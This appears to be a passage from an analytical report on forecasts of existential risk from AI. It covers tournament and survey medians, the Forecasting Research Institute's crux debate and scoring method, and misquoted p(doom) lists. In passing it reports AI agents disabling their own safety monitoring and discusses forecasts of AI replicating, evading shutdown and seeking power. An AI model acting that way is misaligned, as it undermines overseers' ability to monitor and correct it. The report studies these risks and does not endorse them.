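| 75 | 25 | 0.62% |
| 50 | 50 | 1.07% |
| 25 | 75 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 90 | 2.5% |

With equal numbers, the median is the square root of 0.38 × 3, halfway between the two groups on a logarithmic scale. Each of the other rows describes its own mix of participants just as accurately. A real tournament's mix depends on who sees the invitation, who has four months to spare and how many places the organisers reserve for each kind of participant, none of which is evidence about AI.

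Giving every group the same weight doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to decide what counts as a group. The plain average of the four medians in the first table is 2.5%. If an analyst treated all the experts as one group with a median of 3%, the average of the two resulting medians would be 1.7%.

The same applies to ESPAI, which surveys only AI researchers. Its 5% might be a good measure of what they think, but it isn't an estimate from "experts" in general unless nobody else has relevant expertise.

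### Four months of argument

The tournament was meant to change participants' minds and offered money for persuasion, but few were persuaded. Its organisers reported very little convergence within teams, even among the most active participants. Participants exchanged millions of words, but at the end the experts were still far more worried than the superforecasters.

The gap persisted through months of discussion, which makes it harder to dismiss as a product of hasty answers. If people had differed mainly because they hadn't heard each other's arguments, the discussion should have brought them closer. However, written exchanges among busy volunteers may be a poor way to persuade people.

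The organisers later wrote that the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal Bayesians, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already thought. As evidence, they noted that strong proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, where events could soon prove them wrong. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. In 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller debate between forecasters it had chosen for their opposing views.

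### An answer of 2%, or one in 30 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates who were not in the tournament. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked the same pool of people the questions in a different format. Respondents first saw ten probabilities for comparison, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X".

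In the second format, the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes and 1 in 30 million for extinction through AI. The AI estimate was 600,000 times lower than the 2% (1 in 50) from the first format. The typical respondent went from considering extinction through AI 6,000 times as likely as being killed by lightning to considering it 100 times less likely.

A box for a percentage may make people think in whole numbers between 1 and 99. Odds are more familiar from lotteries and freak accidents. The second survey switched to odds and also added examples that drew attention to very rare events, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. A cleaner test would give the same examples as percentages to one group and as odds to another. It could also replace the examples about lightning and presidents with more common events, such as rolling a five with a die.

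The effect of answer format is a worse problem for a pooled figure than ordinary disagreement, because it seems to shift most answers in the same direction. A survey of a million graduates could estimate the median very precisely in either format, and readers would still have to choose between 2% and 0.000003%. The medians from the two formats differ far more than those of the tournament's groups, so a published estimate should include the exact question and the answer format.

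It is unclear whether experts are as easily swayed. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might have influenced ESPAI, but doubt it was as strong, because AI researchers know the subject and have more training with numbers. They also point out that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. If high answers came mainly from inexperience with small probabilities, one would expect the opposite.

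The first argument is plausible, and it probably applies to superforecasters too, since they work with probabilities regularly. The second is weaker. People who worry about AI have a reason to think about it more, so their higher answers may not come from greater skill with small numbers. Even if experts are far less suggestible than the public, their answers could still shift a lot. An effect of only a hundredfold would turn the AI experts' 3% into 0.03%, well below the superforecasters' current median. The experiment included neither group, so it can't show that their answers are wrong, but it does undermine the idea that everyone has a fixed probability in mind and simply reports it.

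### Scoring the forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, on topics including bioweapons, nuclear weapons, climate technology and progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public.

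That tie conceals some large differences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each side had put on what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
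| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. On climate technology, the experts made the larger errors. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, the experts by more.

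The institute compared participants' accuracy on short-range questions with their estimates of several long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so short-range accuracy does not yet show whether the worried or the unworried participants' long-range forecasts deserve more trust. More accurate members of the public tended to see slightly less risk, but this pattern did not appear among the experts.

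Newer evidence also shows that superforecasters underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while AI experts came closer. This weakens the low risk estimates that superforecasters gave because powerful AI seemed far away, but it has little bearing on estimates from those who expected rapid progress and thought people would keep control of the results.

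The check also produced some evidence for pooling. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual forecast by about one standard deviation, a large improvement. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. These were short-range questions, and nobody can yet check whether the median is also more accurate for extinction by 2100.

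### A panel that reports every group

In 2025 the institute began publishing results from a larger and longer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP surveys experts, superforecasters and the general public every month to map "the full spectrum of views". The 339 experts include computer scientists, economists and people from the technology industry. Because many respondents return, the institute can distinguish changes of opinion from changes in the panel's membership.

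The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the eighth round, held in April and May 2026. The round asked about artificial general intelligence, which the institute defined as a commercially available system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a limited cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median of 80%, and their median year was 2047.

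Because the two groups were so close, a combined median would depend very little on how many of each took part. Readers can see this only because the institute published both figures. The groups differed more on whether AI would benefit the United States over the next 20 years, with 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expecting a positive effect.

The years 2039 and 2065 describe how unsure a typical expert is about the date, not how much the experts disagree. The published summary would be identical if every expert had given the same three years. To show disagreement, the institute would have to publish the spread of the experts' median years, for example by giving the year before which a quarter of those medians fall.

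Summaries of LEAP have caused other problems. One early question asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would later judge the pace of AI progress. The institute first reported the answers as if they were direct probabilities of that progress, then corrected its report and the forum post *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog post on another round told "a very different story" from the full report. The question in that round was when AI would outperform superforecasters, so Good Judgment has a commercial interest in it.

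### From several medians to one number

The ninth round of LEAP asked all three groups how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. By September 2026 the institute was quoting a much shorter version of the results. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) opens by contrasting Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction within a few decades with the view of "experts", who see a 0.3% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050.

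The passage is meant to show how widely forecasts vary, yet it reduces a panel of hundreds to one figure for each date. Some of the experts may well be closer to Amodei than to 2%. The difference in wording makes the contrast starker, because the panel's definition of catastrophe includes extinction, so the experts' figure for extinction alone could only be the same or lower.

People have treated the XPT in much the same way. *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote when the results came out in July 2023 that the tournament was supposed to develop "consensus estimates" of global risks. The tournament produced separate estimates from groups that had failed to reach a consensus. People arguing online sometimes cite only the AI experts' median, as a reason to take the danger seriously, and give it as 2%. The AI experts' median was 3%, while 2% was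 the median of the nuclear and biological risk experts and also of the college graduates.

A source that reports each group's median separately can still attach those medians to the wrong question. *Expert Opinion*, a web page about views on AI risk, gives the tournament's medians for extinction through AI as 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, but those were the medians for extinction from any cause. The page's figures are therefore double the experts' median for AI and nearly triple the superforecasters', although its point about persistent disagreement is correct.

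Grace and colleagues report the four medians, their intervals and the group sizes in two sentences, so the full result is short enough to quote.

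## A structured debate between skeptical and concerned forecasters

Some readers blamed the XPT's format for its failure to bring participants' views closer together. Participants had divided their time between AI and several other threats, and the skeptics might never have met anyone who could argue well for concern. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller debate on AI alone, this time mainly to find the cruxes of the disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that resolving even the best crux they identified would probably close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

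### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The institute recruited 11 skeptics from the XPT, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%, and had stood out for careful reasoning and a willingness to collaborate. The institute also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom it expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, suggested the first candidates for this group, and the institute then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

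For eight weeks the two groups read, made forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. Each pair had to summarise each other's views and then try to think of cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The forecasters predicted whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They counted two outcomes as existential catastrophes: human extinction, and a collapse in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

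| Group | Median at start | Range at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Eight weeks of debate seem to have persuaded hardly any participants. The gap between the two groups' medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of the six cited outside events, saying that governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One skeptic doubled a forecast only because most other people's were higher.

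Misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement well. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other side's best arguments, and the lists closely matched what the other side had written. Summarising an argument is a fairly weak test of understanding, but the skeptics had clearly heard the case for worry.

The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the medians of 0.12% and 20% doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. Each median also comes from only 11 people, so replacing one person can change it substantially. If someone with an estimate of 30% had taken the place of the least worried member of the concerned group, that group's median would have been 30% instead of 20%.

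The institute published all 22 forecasts without names, so readers can check this. The most worried skeptic finished at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4%, so these two were closer to each other than to their own groups' medians.

### How the institute scored a crux

Organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, all but one with a deadline around 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four.

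Call the catastrophe U and a yes to the crux question C. Participants gave their probability of C and their probability of U if C happened. The institute worked out their probability of U if C did not happen, because a consistent forecaster's numbers have to satisfy

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U if not C).

It then ranked the questions by two measures. The value of information (VOI) is how much one person can expect to learn from the answer:

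VOI = P(C) × KL[P(U if C), P(U)] + (1 − P(C)) × KL[P(U if not C), P(U)].

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability p has moved from an old one q:

KL[p, q] = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The score is zero if the forecast stays the same. Because it uses logarithms (to base 10 here), a move from 0.1% to 1% counts for far more than a move from 20.1% to 21%. Suppose a forecaster who gives the catastrophe a 20% chance thinks a crux has a 35% chance of resolving yes, and would move to 28% if it did and 15.7% if it resolved no. The crux scores 0.0045, about 2% of the 0.217 that learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score.

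The value of discrimination (VOD) applies to a pair of people, and measures how much the answer should shrink their disagreement:

VOD = D(now) − [w × D(if C) + (1 − w) × D(if not C)].

D is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, which for two forecasts a and b simplifies to (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b). The weight w is the pair's pooled probability of C, which the institute computes from the geometric mean of their odds. A positive score means the answer should bring the two people closer together, and a negative score means it should move them further apart.

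The institute illustrates the measure with a skeptic and a concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe, if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Their odds of a yes are 0.176 and 0.460. The geometric mean is √(0.176 × 0.460) = 0.285, which converts to a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is therefore

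0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

one point less than today. On the logarithmic measure, D is 0.493 now, 0.696 after a yes and 0.401 after a no. The expected value is 0.466, a reduction of about 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues give the reduction as 5.35% and the expected gap as 21.48 points, which is what one gets by taking 5.35% off the original 22.7. The plain average of the gaps gives a slightly smaller reduction, 4.6%.

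A yes on the crux would push Blake and Yael further apart. Their gap shrinks on average only because a no is more likely and they disagree about how likely it is. By her own probabilities, Yael's average future forecast equals her current 22.9%, as it must for any consistent forecaster. It drops to 21.9% only when the pair's 22.2% chance of a yes replaces her 31.5%. If two people give a crux the same chance of a yes, neither measure of the gap can be expected to shrink.

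A question is a good crux only if people disagree about the answer but agree that it matters. One question was whether, by 2030, the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release. The median concerned participant gave this an 80% chance and the median skeptic 10%, but the typical member of each group would not have changed their forecast of catastrophe whatever the answer.

Some researchers use "crux" more loosely. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) defines cruxes in one of its prompts as the sub-questions on which forecasters would disagree, although it also instructs language models to focus on those that would shift the estimate most. Under the definition alone, mandatory testing would be a strong crux.

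### The strongest cruxes before 2030

The table shows some of the highest-scoring questions and two expected to widen the gap. Each figure is a median, and medians in the same row can come from different people, so they don't combine as neatly as Blake's and Yael's numbers.

| Event by about 2030 | Chance: concerned, skeptics | Concerned forecast: if yes, if no | Skeptics' forecast: if yes, if no | Share of gap closed |
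|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gather resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.1% | 5.35% |
| A robot run by AI assembles a complex model car | 20%, 5% | 25%, 20% | 0.20%, 0.12% | 2.81% |
| Major powers at war for a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 18.9% | 0.20%, 0.12% | 2.11% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system that sought power | 30%, 5% | 30%, 17.8% | 0.20%, 0.12% | 2.01% |
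| AI becomes 100 times more efficient within a month | 15%, 2% | 32%, 23.1% | 0.30%, 0.10% | 1.43% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematics problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 23.8% | 0.12%, 0.10% | −1.64% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.10%, 0.10% | −10.33% |

The question about replication refers to METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. This question, counting a quicker version of it, was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. Most skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would worry them. However, most of the expected narrowing of the disagreement would come from years without such a demonstration, which would reassure the concerned group.

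It would be surprising if one question could do much more than five percent, low as that sounds. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The 2030 deadline also leaves 70 years in which the catastrophe could still happen.

Several answers together might close more of the gap, but participants never forecast combinations of events, and adding up the percentages doesn't work for events that tend to occur together. A related paper, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), tested a way for experts to link such questions into a simplified network of probabilities.

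Participants on each side said they would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. If the median superforecaster came to see at least a 5% risk of extinction, the median skeptic would move to 1%. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would drop to 6%, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change theirs. Participants would probably take a change of mind among people whose judgement they trust as a sign that convincing evidence had turned up, rather than simply follow the crowd.

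Conditional forecasts are hard to make, and the scores are rough. The institute asked twice about a scenario in which AI causes two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the chance of existential catastrophe at 37% if this happened. After about an hour, the median was 17%, so the scenario had gone from raising their concern to lowering it. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Many of the rankings could also change with a different 11 people on each side.

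### Where the cruxes stood in December 2026

The mathematics question has the clearest answer so far. It asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and a proof made with AI settled it in November 2026. The skeptics had considered such a result twice as likely as the concerned group had. The proof is one of the most impressive things AI has done since 2023, but based on the two groups' earlier answers, it should barely change their disagreement, leaving their medians about 20 points apart.

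The question about replication remains open. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July, mainly because their capabilities were limited. METR therefore doesn't seem to think the models can spread by themselves and resist shutdown. But it also reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. With four years left, the probability of a yes looks much higher than the skeptics' 1%.

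Forecasters could still interpret "evade being deactivated" differently. An AI that rents servers from several cloud companies, and restarts its copies when one company deletes them, would arguably qualify. Breaking into secured data centres and hiding there is much harder, and it is unclear whether the question requires this.

Part of what the power-seeking question describes has already happened. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. Attempts to get around a developer's controls count as power-seeking under the crux's definition. But the question resolves yes only if a developer also tries to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million to develop, and stopping one misbehaving agent would hardly qualify.

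Robots have also improved. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Assembling a detailed model car from written instructions is harder, but it no longer seems far-fetched that a robot will do it by 2030.

The answer to the question about alignment researchers may turn out to be no. One of the five is Paul Christiano, who told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. Takeover isn't the same as existential catastrophe, and the other four could still make the answer yes. But if the answer is no, the concerned group would become more worried while most skeptics wouldn't change their views, and the gap between the groups would grow.

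### Eighty years or a thousand

At one participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider range of disasters caused by AI over a much longer period, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these disasters first happens | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
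| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues subtract the last row from 100% and conclude that the concerned group sees a 40% chance of severe harm within a thousand years and the skeptics a 30% chance. But the first three rows add up to 39% for the concerned group and 39.6% for the skeptics. The two results differ because medians of separate questions don't have to add up to 100%, and the skeptics' four medians come to nearly 110%. The long-run gap could therefore be ten percentage points or close to zero, depending on which medians one uses.

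In the survey, widening the outcome and lengthening the period affected the disagreement differently. At the end of the project, the concerned group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 167 times the skeptics' median. For the wider list of disasters by 2100, it was less than five times as high, but the gap grew from about 20 to 27 percentage points. Only lengthening the period reduced both the ratio and the percentage-point gap.

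The groups largely agree that powerful AI is likely by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by then. They differ on how soon AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median year was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never".

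Many skeptics expected that a long tail of tasks would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly, and that governments or companies would hold back dangerous systems. The skeptics' median forecast was about a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

The groups also differ on extinction: the concerned forecasters' median probability that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the skeptics' was about 0.02%. Most of the skeptics' 7.6% for the period before 2100 came from futures in which people survive but live badly.

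The two groups seem to disagree mainly about how soon a disaster would come and how complete it would be. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", but a reader who saw only the 0.12% figure might conclude that the skeptics consider AI safe. The thousand-year figures deserve little trust, since most evidence on forecasting skill concerns events within two years.

### What dated questions miss

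Critics might say that a list of events with deadlines was unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the two sides understand the world differently. Rosenberg and colleagues partly agree. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to start from what happened to other large animals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would survive alongside something smarter.

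The two groups used the same kind of argument to reach opposite conclusions. Skeptics listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, multiplied the probabilities, and got a small chance of extinction. Concerned participants did the same with everything that would have to go right for humanity to survive, and got a small chance of survival. One participant called these approaches "default-success" and "default-failure". It's hard to think of an event before 2030 that would show which default is correct.

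Forecasters can also imagine the same event differently. When asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a concerned forecaster might picture a system holding out against governments, while a skeptic might picture a program that only technically meets the definition. They would then seem to disagree about what the event means, even if they would react the same way to any particular case.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the root disagreements about existential risk from AI by type. About 40% concern causal models (what leads to what), 26% forecasts, 19% facts and 11% values. Questions with deadlines are best suited to disagreements about forecasts and facts, which together make up less than half. The small share for values suggests that the two sides differ more in how they think the world works than in what they care about.

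The criticism that cruxes miss worldviews is therefore largely right, but the search for cruxes was still useful because it showed that answering several commonly debated questions, such as whether AI will speed up US economic growth before 2030, would not change the typical participant's mind. The failure to find a strong crux is also only weak evidence of a clash of worldviews, because the early deadline and the skeptics' very low initial forecasts would have kept crux scores low anyway.

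### Two clusters of beliefs and the effect of familiarity

Severin Field looked for worldviews more directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% responded. Two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme.

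Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found that some answers tended to go together. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we could always turn off a misbehaving AI and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Field calls this view "AI as controllable tool". People with the opposite view, "AI as uncontrollable agent", tended to expect that advanced AI would develop a drive for self-preservation and to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

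These clusters of beliefs don't prove that the respondents form two camps, because the same correlations would appear if people were spread evenly between the two views. When asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, 43% agreed, and the average answer was 3.13 on a scale from 1 to 5. Either two camps or an even spread could produce those figures. The respondents also had some common ground, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

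Field also found that survey respondents who knew more about AI safety were more concerned. Instrumental convergence is the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and gather resources, and only 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well. Field also asked about scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

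That may be true of some people, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so one explains only about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry could also have led people to learn about the concept, just as it could have led some ESPAI respondents to think more about AI risk. And the survey deliberately included safety researchers, who know the terms from their work and probably chose that work because they were concerned. Even ten such people among the 111 respondents could produce much of a correlation this weak.

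In an experiment within Field's survey, respondents read a randomly assigned passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article on AI that didn't mention existential risk, and then rated the statements again. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that exposure to the arguments makes people worry, because only 87 people got that far, about 22 per passage, and five minutes of reading doesn't give someone real knowledge of a field.

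The skeptics in the institute's debate had far more exposure. They read about AI risk, questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and spent a median of 80 hours on the project. Their median forecast rose by 0.02 percentage points. They were unusually hard to persuade, since the institute had picked them from people who still put the risk below 1% after months of debate in the XPT. Learning the arguments might change the forecast of an engineer new to them by more. Testing this would require teaching the subject properly to a random selection of such engineers and comparing their forecasts with those of engineers who had not taken the course.

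## Public lists of individual p(doom) figures

Public lists of p(doom) figures name each person, so readers can see at once that Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree almost completely. But the people listed answered different questions, in one case 15 years ago, whereas the 22 anonymous forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate all answered the same question.

### The lists and their compilers

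PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, keeps a *List of p(doom) values* that journalists and researchers often use. It ranks 22 individuals and four groups from most to least worried, with five other dangers in the same column for comparison. One round of Russian roulette, a 1 in 6 chance of death, comes just below Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Ten rounds, a 1 − (5/6)^10 or 84% chance if the player spins the cylinder each time, come just above Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. The Russian roulette comparisons are memorable, but they place personal judgements beside odds that anyone can calculate from the number of chambers.

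PauseAI warns on its p(doom) page that people define doom differently and often give no time horizon, which makes their figures "a bit difficult" to compare. The page ends with an appeal to join the campaign, whereas an earlier draft ended by inviting readers to work out their own estimates. That draft also ranked people in the opposite order, with LeCun at the top.

Wikipedia's volunteer-edited table had 39 names in early November 2026, including company heads, two Nobel laureates, two technology journalists and a live streamer. Their figures ran from 0% (the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen) to as high as 99.999999% (Yampolskiy). Nine entries had no date.

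Newspapers and newsletters print shorter lists. In September 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) summarised five people's views and linked to PauseAI's list, and Shendruk printed a table of five people's figures. Both included Elon Musk, at around 20% in one and 10–30% in the other.

The term p(doom) seems to date from a 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong, and it remained an in-joke for more than a decade. It reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of disaster. Shendruk recalls that the New York Times called it a "morbid new statistic" that year. Interviewers now ask guests for their number. Four of Wikipedia's entries come from interviews by Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates.

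### Six figures and the statements behind them

All six figures below appear in Wikipedia's table. The other columns show what each person was talking about.

| Person | Listed figure | Event | Period | Assumption | Date of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade | None stated | September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AI Security Institute | 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None stated | Superintelligence is created (according to Wikipedia's note) | October 2026 |
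| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated | September 2025 |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 50% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Within 10 years of powerful AI | Powerful AI is built | April 2023 |
| Holden Karnofsky, formerly Open Philanthropy | 10–90% | AI takeover | None stated | Transformative AI comes very soon | August 2022 |
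| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 5–50% | Human extinction | Within about a year of human-level AI | The AI is badly made | 2011 |

Christiano published a set of estimates in 2023 because people had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast. He put the chance of an AI takeover, which he thought many people might survive, at 22%. He added 9% for most people dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other permanent failures. The total is 46%, which is rounded to 50% in the lists. He put the chance that most people would die within ten years of powerful AI at only 20%. He also wrote that his answer could be 33% one day and 66% another.

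PauseAI lists Karnofsky's p(doom) as 10–90% and ranks him next to people who said 50%. The range covers the opinions he found reasonable and isn't his own estimate. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone confident enough to put the odds of a takeover below 10% or above 90%. He was also "nearcasting", which he explains on his blog, Cold Takes, as assuming that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's.

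Legg's answer was "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and he added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. TIME dates the interview to 2011. Wikipedia's table gives the date as May 2025, which is when an editor looked up the page, and *The Economics of p(doom)* quotes the range next to Legg's current job title as if it were his present view.

Amodei's statement is vague about both the event and the date. The Forecasting Research Institute has described his estimate as a 25% chance of extinction within a few decades. Unless he was more specific elsewhere, the institute added both details.

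A person can also hold two figures at once. Hinton has said that his own impression of the risk is above 50%, but that he lowers it to 10–20% to account for other people's views. Scribner reports that in August 2026 he gave 10–20% again and described giving such estimates as "just making a wild guess". *The Economics of p(doom)* lists him at 50%. Either figure is defensible, but an average that mixes personal impressions with adjusted estimates counts some people's opinions twice.

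A table compiled by AI Impacts is more careful than the popular lists because it gives the year, the exact event and the source for each estimate. The philosopher Toby Ord therefore appears in it twice. He gave a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and a 20% chance that humanity fails to survive and stay in charge if something more intelligent than us is created this century. The two events differ slightly, but the figures are consistent if Ord put the chance of creating such an intelligence at 50%, since half of 20% is 10%. Assumptions alone can thus double an estimate. *We made a map of the doom debate*, a forum post, proposes that every estimate state an event, a set of assumptions and a time frame.

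Sorting these figures in one column makes unlike things look equal. Irving and Christiano are both listed at 50%, although Irving meant that everyone dies and Christiano mostly meant other outcomes. Hubinger's "more than 10%" looks about the same as Ord's 10%, but Hubinger was talking about ten years and Ord about a century. Hubinger didn't say how much of the danger he expects after those ten years. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade until 2100, the total would be 1 − 0.9^7.4, or 54%, but if nearly all the danger came in the first ten years, the total would be little more than 10%. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, another compilation, converts some estimates into a yearly risk, but notes that this can't be done for the AI researchers' 10% because their survey set no date.

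### How "more than 10%" travelled

Hubinger's figure became famous because he gave it in reply to a colleague's resignation post. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally thought the chance was ">10% within the next decade". Their colleague Samuel Marks agreed that extinction or something similarly bad could come within a few years. Neither Coxon nor Marks gave a probability. Fortune (2026) reported two days later that Coxon's post had over 150 million views.

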